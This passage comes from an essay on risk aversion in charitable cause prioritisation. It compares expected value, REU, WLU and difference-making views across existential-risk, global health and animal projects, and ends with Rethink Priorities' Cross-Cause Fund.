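One of the scores looks wrong. A project with a 10% chance of backfiring scores −1.2, while another with the same chance of backfiring but a smaller benefit when it succeeds scores 0.3. DMREU should not penalize a project for removing more risk when the odds of backfiring are the same. Chance probably explains the result, because simulated catastrophes are so rare that a few of them can change a score. Chance may also explain why the long-term conservative project's WLU score went from −2 to −3.8 between the two versions of the main table, although none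 of the listed corrections concerned it. Small differences between scores therefore mean little, but the contrast between projects that often backfire and those that rarely do appears throughout.

### How far to trust the inputs

Duffy acknowledges that many of her inputs are guesses or personal judgments, and she presents her results as conditional on them. Several assumptions in the follow-up favour existential risk work: every project has a positive expected value, a backfire raises the risk by no more than a success would have lowered it, and even the cautious scenarios include a 20% chance that $100 million has some effect.

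Other assumptions favour the alternatives. She treats the possible harms of health and animal projects as small, and she assumes that spending on them will have some effect if the animals are sentient. The case for hens also depends heavily on their welfare range. If it is only 0.01 to 0.04, hen campaigns avert about 73 DALYs per $1,000, which is four times as many as nets rather than 60 times as many. One reader objected to using DALYs because they measure health and not welfare. Pain relief can matter enormously to someone dying of cancer and hardly change the DALY count, and it is even less clear what a DALY means for a hen.

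Duffy also models only a single donation to a single cause, ignores diminishing returns and counts only direct effects. One indirect effect is that people whose lives are saved eat farmed animals, which a reader of the follow-up estimated reduces the value of GiveWell's top charities by about 9%. That would hardly affect a comparison in which projects differ by factors of a hundred. The odds of backfiring matter much more because they can change an existential risk project from excellent to harmful. They are also among the hardest inputs to estimate.

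### Averting a catastrophe or lowering its probability

A forum reader thought it was a mistake to give a project credit only for catastrophes it actually averts. If someone's paper inspires a colleague who later makes the breakthrough that saves everyone, nobody will ever know the paper mattered. The reader also found it strange to wait for the outcome before judging whether an action was right.

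The complaint about waiting is not quite fair, since a donor can calculate DMREU in advance from the probabilities, as with expected value. But the complaint about credit has some merit, because many existential risk projects aim to make a catastrophe less likely and can't avert one alone. Duffy accepts that someone might "quite reasonably" find the first two models too risk-averse, and offers EDM in response. She also suggests a middle position, where a project earns credit if it was a necessary part of a group of projects that together averted a catastrophe, but leaves this to future research.

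The long-term conservative project is worse than doing nothing under the DMREU model but far better than hen campaigns under the EDM model, even though the facts about the project are the same. A donor who dislikes futility therefore has to decide whether lowering a risk counts as achieving something before she can tell what her attitude implies she should fund.

### Can a little confidence in expected value settle the matter?

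A donor may be unsure which attitude to risk is right. One proposal, maximizing expected choiceworthiness, is to average each option's value across the theories she takes seriously, weighted by her confidence in each. *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, a post on the blog The Ethical Economist, applies this to existential risk. The blogger has most confidence in risk-neutral expected value, and reasons that if existential risk work is hugely valuable on that theory, it will "swamp" everything else. The blogger grants that the work may be that valuable in only a few unlikely scenarios.

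In *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) goes further and argues that even slight confidence in fanaticism is enough for it to dominate. Suppose you are unsure whether value has an upper limit. Getting 10 billion units if there is no limit seems better than getting 50,000 units if there is one. A minuscule chance of infinite value if there is no limit seems better still, at least to a fanatic. So the minuscule chance is also better than the 50,000 units. A commenter, Michael O'Connor, replied that this treats value as something we can count on one scale whichever theory is true, like apples or money. Bentham's Bulldog answered that the argument needs only a few comparisons between theories, not a common unit. But someone who doubts that value on one theory can be compared with value on another will doubt those comparisons too.

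Even with a common unit, Duffy's figures don't favour every existential risk project. Suppose a donor divides her confidence between expected value and moderate DMREU and treats their units as equal, although Duffy warns that units can differ between columns. The long-term conservative project beats hen campaigns once she gives expected value more than about 15% of her confidence, so expected value can swamp DMREU even when she gives it little weight. The risky project needs about 67% because its loss on DMREU is twice its gain on expected value, which shows that a risk-averse theory can swamp expected value when a project can backfire.

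Rethink Priorities later argued, when announcing a fund that gives across causes, that backing a single cause requires extremely high confidence about moral weights, the effects of our actions and attitudes to risk. That doesn't answer the swamping argument, which is supposed to work even with very little confidence in expected value. Questioning the averaging is more promising. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, points out that averaging across theories has the same problem with fanaticism as expected value. Defenders of averaging could borrow a solution from decision theory or rescale the theories so that none has outsized stakes. Baker doubts the first solution, argues that the second fails, and concludes that rival ways of handling moral uncertainty look better because they are not fanatical.

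### Does risk aversion avoid fanaticism?

*Rethink's CURVE Sequence* also argues that risk aversion "doesn't even avoid fanaticism", though avoiding it was one of the main reasons for considering risk aversion. If neither option can do harm, a 1 in 100 million chance of a vast benefit has a higher expected value than a 0.5 chance of a modest one when the vast benefit is more than 0.5 / 10⁻⁸ = 5 × 10⁷ times as large. With squared probabilities, it has to be more than 0.25 / 10⁻¹⁶ = 2.5 × 10¹⁵ times as large. That threshold is 50 million times higher, but a large enough benefit would still exceed it.

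Rethink Priorities' leaders concede in *How Rethink Priorities is Addressing Risk and Uncertainty* (2023) that neither REU nor WLU logically rules out fanaticism, though they note that WLU tends to give long shots negative scores in practice. A forum reader pointed out that WLU can rule out fanaticism if the weight on a gain shrinks as fast as the gain grows, because no payoff can then add more than a fixed amount. But a donor could get the same protection without a new decision rule by capping utility and maximizing its expected value.

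The charge has less force when a project can backfire. In the invented example with a 0.001% chance of success and a 0.0005% chance of harm, no increase in V makes DMREU positive, so the prospect of a bigger future can't persuade a donor using that rule. But the same reader noted that if V is vast, a project looks overwhelmingly good just above the break-even odds and overwhelmingly bad just below them. The donor's choice then depends on differences in probability that nobody can measure.

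Another way to deal with long shots is to treat some tiny probabilities as zero. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* defends this on the grounds that our evidence is usually too coarse to give very improbable outcomes a definite probability. A donor who agreed could ignore Pascal's mugger without being risk averse. She could still fund an existential risk project if there were good evidence for its small chance of success.

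## 2024 to 2026: which projects survive, and whether making a difference should matter

Clatterbuck gave her talk in early 2024 at EA Global, a conference for the effective altruism movement. Wanting to avoid the worst outcomes generally favours existential risk work, but she gave two reasons why someone who wants this shouldn't support every project that aims to prevent extinction.

One is that backfire matters more to such a person than to an expected value maximizer, because it raises the probability of the outcome she fears most. The other is that extinction may not be the worst outcome. Humanity could survive for a very long time in a terrible state, with more factory farming, huge numbers of mistreated digital minds, or people living miserably under an AI dictatorship. Someone who fears these futures may care more about the quality of humanity's future than about preventing extinction.

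### When survival is the greater risk

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) had already taken the second point to an alarming conclusion. He imagines a donor choosing between a charity that makes extinction slightly less likely and one that works toward a painless end to humanity. In the best future, 10 billion people at a time live superbly for a billion years, which he values at 10¹⁹ units. In the worst, the same number live in misery for just as long, which he values at −10¹⁹. He values a middling future at 10¹¹ and extinction within a century at 10⁴. He gives extinction a probability of 1 in 100, the happy future 1 in 100,000 and the miserable future 1 in 10 million.

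Each charity changes the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the probabilities of the other futures adjust in proportion to their size. Preventing extinction therefore makes both the happy and the miserable future slightly more likely. On expected value, the gain from the happy future is 100 times the loss from the miserable one. REU gives less weight to the small chance of the best outcome and more to the small chance of the worst. If it raises probabilities to the power of 1.5, the loss is about three times the gain, and the donor should fund the charity that makes extinction more likely. On these figures, the recommendation changes at an exponent of about 1.4.

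That is only moderate risk aversion. At an exponent of 1.5, a birdwatcher would be as happy with about 35 new species for certain as with an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Pettigrew also thinks the conclusion may apply to donors who aren't risk-averse themselves. If three of eight roped climbers would rather turn back than risk serious injury, he thinks their leader should turn back, even if the other five would go on. Likewise, he thinks a donor whose choice affects future people should give extra weight to the risk-averse among them.

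REU's recommendation to prevent an unlikely catastrophe can therefore reverse when a worse outcome is possible. Pettigrew found that the result held at any probability of extinction, but it depends on the probability of the miserable future. If that future is less than about 40% as likely as he assumes, a donor with an exponent of 1.5 should go back to preventing extinction. The result also weakens if the charities spend some of their money improving whatever future there is, though a more risk-averse donor would need a much larger improvement to change her mind.

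Pettigrew doesn't say that anyone should hasten extinction. He expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with longtermists' account of value or with their consequentialism, but he remains agnostic. Under his model, a donor who accepts the framework also has a reason to work on making bad futures less likely, as Clatterbuck suggested.

### Which projects hold up

Clatterbuck then asked whether any project does well under all three kinds of risk aversion. Such a project would need a low chance of backfiring, predictable effects, and some benefit even if no catastrophe was coming. She gave examples from biosecurity but warned that this part of the talk was speculative.

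She put protective equipment and air filtration first. Their expected value may be fairly low, but it is hard to see how they could make a pandemic more likely, and they prevent ordinary illness too. Technology for producing mRNA vaccines quickly came second. It has a higher expected value and would save lives in smaller outbreaks, but it might also make viruses easier to engineer. Searching for dangerous viruses in the wild or creating them in laboratories came last. This could let scientists prepare vaccines before a pandemic starts, but the same information could help someone cause one. Her AI ranking was even more tentative. She placed governance and evaluations above a pause in development, which might let bad actors get ahead, and placed building new agentic capabilities last.

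Predictability matters most to people who are averse to ambiguity. Clatterbuck pointed out that the effects of giving a hospital protective equipment are fairly easy to predict, but the effects of changing American democracy are very hard to predict. Policies to prevent nuclear war are also hard to assess, because governments react to one another and a well-meant measure could make war more likely.

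These rankings are judgments, and nobody modeled the projects. They also give more weight to safety than to the size of the benefit. A donor mainly concerned with the very worst pandemics could reasonably rank vaccines above protective equipment if she thought vaccines would prevent many more deaths.

An audience member asked whether the research had changed Clatterbuck's own attitudes. She said she was fairly averse to worst-case outcomes, and that she had found difference-making plausible for a while but was now less drawn to it. She had become much more averse to ambiguity after seeing how much the value of existential risk work depended on whether a chance was one in 100,000, one in a million or one in a billion, when she had no information to settle which it was.

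### The case against difference-making

In July 2024 Clatterbuck published an essay on whether it makes sense to be risk-averse about the difference one makes. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) raise the main objection in *On the desire to make a difference*, arguing that this attitude conflicts with benevolence, which they understand as wanting the world to be better.

Their example uses a fair coin. The world will be worth 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and a donor can add to that value in one of two ways. The amount x is positive.

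| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Value if the donor does nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Added by A | 10 | 10 |
| Added by B | 0 | 20 + x |
| Total after A | 20 | 10 |
| Total after B | 10 | 20 + x |

A gives the world an even chance of being worth 10 or 20. B gives it an even chance of being worth 10 or 20 + x. B is therefore at least as likely as A to reach any level of value, and more likely to reach some levels above 20, which means that B stochastically dominates A. Anyone who cares only about how good the world is should choose B.

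A donor who cares about her own difference sees a certain gain of 10 from A and an even chance of 20 + x or nothing from B. Under Buchak's rule with squared probabilities, A scores 10 and B scores 0.25 × (20 + x), so she chooses A whenever x is below 20. A donor who values each difference at its square root and maximizes expected value switches at the same point, so the result isn't specific to Buchak's rule.

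Greaves and colleagues add that several such donors can together do less good than they could have. Suppose two people can each choose a safe project that saves two lives but does harm equivalent to losing x lives, or a risky one with a 50% chance of saving four lives and a 50% chance of saving none. If both choose risky projects, exactly one will succeed. With squared probabilities, the safe project scores 2 − x and the risky one scores 1, so both people choose the safe project if x is below 1. If x is 0.9, together they do the equivalent of saving 2.2 lives, when the two risky projects would have been certain to save four.

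Ambiguity aversion has a similar problem. In one example, two donors can each bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls or on one with unknown proportions. One donor bets on red and the other on black. A winning bet saves 10 lives with the known urn and slightly more with the unknown one. Each donor may prefer the known urn, yet if both used the unknown urn, one of them would be certain to win and more people would survive.

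Greaves and her colleagues also question whether ambiguity aversion favours global health. It does if the donor dislikes ambiguity about what her own money achieves. But the probability of extinction is unknown whether or not she donates, and there is no particular reason to think that working to reduce it makes the total value of the world more ambiguous. Clatterbuck's growing aversion to ambiguity therefore counts against existential risk work only if she applies it to the difference a project makes.

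The paper doesn't conclude that wanting to make a difference is wrong, since things besides benevolence may matter morally. Its authors suggest that people who still prefer A may want their own lives to be meaningful. Clatterbuck doubts that this is the whole explanation, because people may object to a switch like Jane's, from child malnutrition to insect farms, even though the meaning of their own lives isn't at stake.

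### Three possible defences

Clatterbuck's essay considers three ways to defend difference-making, without endorsing any of them. The most practical defense is that donors usually know far more about what their money will add than about how much value the world will contain. Someone who wants the best world might therefore do well to focus on her own contribution, just as people may do more good overall by looking after their own families, whose needs they know best.

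The weakness of difference-making is that it discards information about the rest of the world. In the coin case, B is the better choice because it pays off exactly when the world would otherwise be worse. Clatterbuck suggests using difference-making only where there is no such link. If a project's payoff is independent of the background value (what the world would contain anyway), and A's worst result is better than B's, she says B cannot stochastically dominate A. She thinks choosing malaria nets over existential risk work, or people over shrimp, probably passes this test. Even so, she says difference-making is "not always, maybe not very often" a good route to the best world.

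Her second defence is that actually causing something good may matter morally. If two people drive home drunk and only one hits a child, we judge that driver more harshly, although both took the same risk. Perhaps we should also give more credit to people whose actions help than to those who only made a good outcome more likely.

The philosopher Richard Chappell objected that this seems to justify pushing a paramedic aside to save a patient yourself, even if you are less competent. Clatterbuck called the objection very difficult. She suggested that it could matter only that someone makes a difference, no matter who, or that people deserve credit only if they make the good outcome more likely. Either change removes the reason to push the paramedic aside. But if it doesn't matter who makes the difference, a donor has less reason to insist that her own gift succeed, and can ask what all donors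 achieve together. Clatterbuck notes that thinking about a whole community leaves more room for risky projects.

Finally, difference-making might be defended on the grounds that improvement is good in itself. Many people think a life that starts badly and gets steadily better is better than one that starts well and ends in misery, even if both contain the same total happiness. If the same is true of the world, a benevolent person has a reason to care about changes as well as totals. But this defence fits difference-making poorly, because making a difference means making things better than they would have been, not better than they were. A donor who slows a famine makes a large difference even if everyone is worse off than the year before.

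### The value that exists anyway

Clatterbuck's test for avoiding dominated choices works if there is a limit to how bad the background could be. Without a limit, comparing the worst results is not enough to tell whether a choice is dominated. The philosopher Christian Tarsney has shown that if we are uncertain enough about the background, an option with a higher expected value will usually stochastically dominate a safer one. The exceptions include long shots with a minuscule chance of success.

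An invented example shows how this can happen. One option adds 1 unit of value for certain, and the other has a 1% chance of adding 200. Suppose the background value is as likely to be above zero as below it, its average distance from zero is 200, and larger distances are exponentially less likely. Without the donor, the world has a 50% chance of being worth at least zero. The sure thing raises this to 50.25% and the long shot to 50.32%. The long shot also gives a higher chance of reaching any other level of value, so it dominates. Yet a donor who squares probabilities and counts only the difference she makes scores the sure thing at 1 and the long shot at 0.02.

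Whether a preference for malaria nets passes Clatterbuck's test therefore depends on how uncertain the background is and how small the existential risk project's chance of success is. She isn't sure Tarsney's result shows that the cautious donor is wrong. In such cases, neither option would dominate the other if we knew the background exactly, so perhaps the mistake is to let uncertainty about the background decide the matter.

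She also sees a dilemma that makes it hard to find an acceptable form of risk aversion in general. If a donor counts the background, her gift is tiny by comparison, so she should behave almost like an expected value maximizer, just as a millionaire has little reason to worry about a $10 bet. If she leaves the background out, she may choose dominated options.

This dilemma is less serious for existential risk than for malaria nets. The benefit of nets is small and mostly unrelated to how the rest of the world turns out. A successful existential risk project pays off only if the world was otherwise heading for catastrophe, and it saves most of the background itself. A donor who counts the background and wants to avoid the worst can therefore still value such a project quite differently from an expected value maximizer, as Pettigrew's model shows.

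### Attempts at repair

St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, sympathizes with difference-making but thinks the standard version gives doing nothing a special status. Almost any action might, through a long chain of events, cause a tornado in one place and prevent one in another. Suppose a tornado is 50% likely whether or not the donor acts, but would occur under one choice exactly when it would not under the other. So acting has an even chance of making things one unit better or one unit worse. With squared probabilities, acting scores −0.5, so on the standard version the donor should do nothing, even though the chance of a tornado is the same either way.

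One of his repairs lines up the results of each option from worst to best before comparing them. In the tornado case, acting and not acting are then equal. In the coin case, doing nothing gives 0 and 10, A gives 10 and 20, and B gives 10 and 20 + x. A's differences are now 10 and 10, and B's are 10 and 10 + x, so the donor correctly chooses B. However, these are no longer the differences she would make in any actual situation. Her choice also depends on people and animals she cannot affect, and St Jules notes that, by Tarsney's argument, this could restore the case for betting on the far future.

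He also suggests giving less than proportional weight to both large benefits and large harms, so that remote chances of disaster can't paralyse the donor. This doesn't solve the coin case, because with his illustrative arctangent function and the units in the table, A beats B however large x is. A third approach is to stop treating inaction as the baseline and compare every option with every other. But then the choice between two projects can depend on whether a third is available, and some versions favour long shots even more than expected value does.

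### What Rethink Priorities does now

Before any of this, Rethink Priorities had decided not to rely on a single attitude to risk. In November 2023 its leaders said they would calculate REU and WLU alongside expected value, look for options that did well on all three, and generally diversify. The organization argued that no case for one theory over the others was decisive, and that someone might need more than 90% confidence in one theory, or in a group of theories that agreed, before the rest stopped mattering.

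The same approach underlies the Cross-Cause Fund, which Rethink Priorities launched in May 2026 to divide donations among global health, animal and catastrophic risk funds. The fund combines 14 worldviews, each with its own moral weights, attitude to risk and view of the future. Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first round distributed more than $700,000. A companion tool, Donor Compass, lets people enter their own assumptions.

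According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, a risk-averse worldview penalizes a fund for the chance that it has no impact or does harm, which is difference-making risk aversion. The model applies this penalty to what each fund adds, so it doesn't directly represent someone who wants to avoid the worst states of the world. The model also treats helping an animal that may not be sentient as a gamble. For example, helping a chicken with a 50% chance of feeling pain counts as risky, even though helping one that certainly feels half as much as a person does not.

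Separate settings address some of the concerns behind ambiguity aversion. Within a worldview, they can reduce the weight of extreme estimates or exclude effects when it is unclear whether they are good or bad. Rethink Priorities staff explained that five of the worldviews, with 30% of the total weight, give no weight to anything more than 100 years away.

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* shows how much these settings matter. In one example, a risk-neutral donor who values only people and gives some weight to the far future should put all $10 million into Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity fund, which scores about 10³¹ while GiveWell scores 20,000. The next example reduces the weight of the best 2.5% of simulated results, down to zero for the very best. Sentinel Bio's score becomes negative, GiveWell's hardly changes, and all the money goes to GiveWell. The adjustment discounts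 the most extreme successes but not the most extreme harms, so it does more than make the donor sceptical of extreme numbers.

If she gives the sceptical view 80% of her confidence and splits the budget between the views in proportion, GiveWell gets $8 million and Sentinel Bio $2 million. If she averages the scores instead, Sentinel Bio gets everything, because its risk-neutral score is so large. Averaging counts against the AI safety fund, because its possible loss on the sceptical view is about 25 times its gain on the risk-neutral one. She would need to be roughly 96% confident in risk neutrality for the fund's average score to be positive.

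Risk attitudes also limit how much other assumptions can change the results. The fund initially cut the estimated effectiveness of work outside AI by 40%, to allow for the chance that AI makes it pointless. Marcus Davis, Rethink Priorities' chief executive, said he based this figure on informal conversations and his own judgment. Raising the cut to 90% moved little extra money to AI safety, partly because funding it still requires a worldview that allows for backing long shots.

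As a fund grows, its extra money may have a smaller chance of achieving anything, or a greater chance of doing harm. Rethink Priorities' model currently represents both as the same decline in effectiveness, but a risk-averse donor who fears doing harm would treat them very differently.
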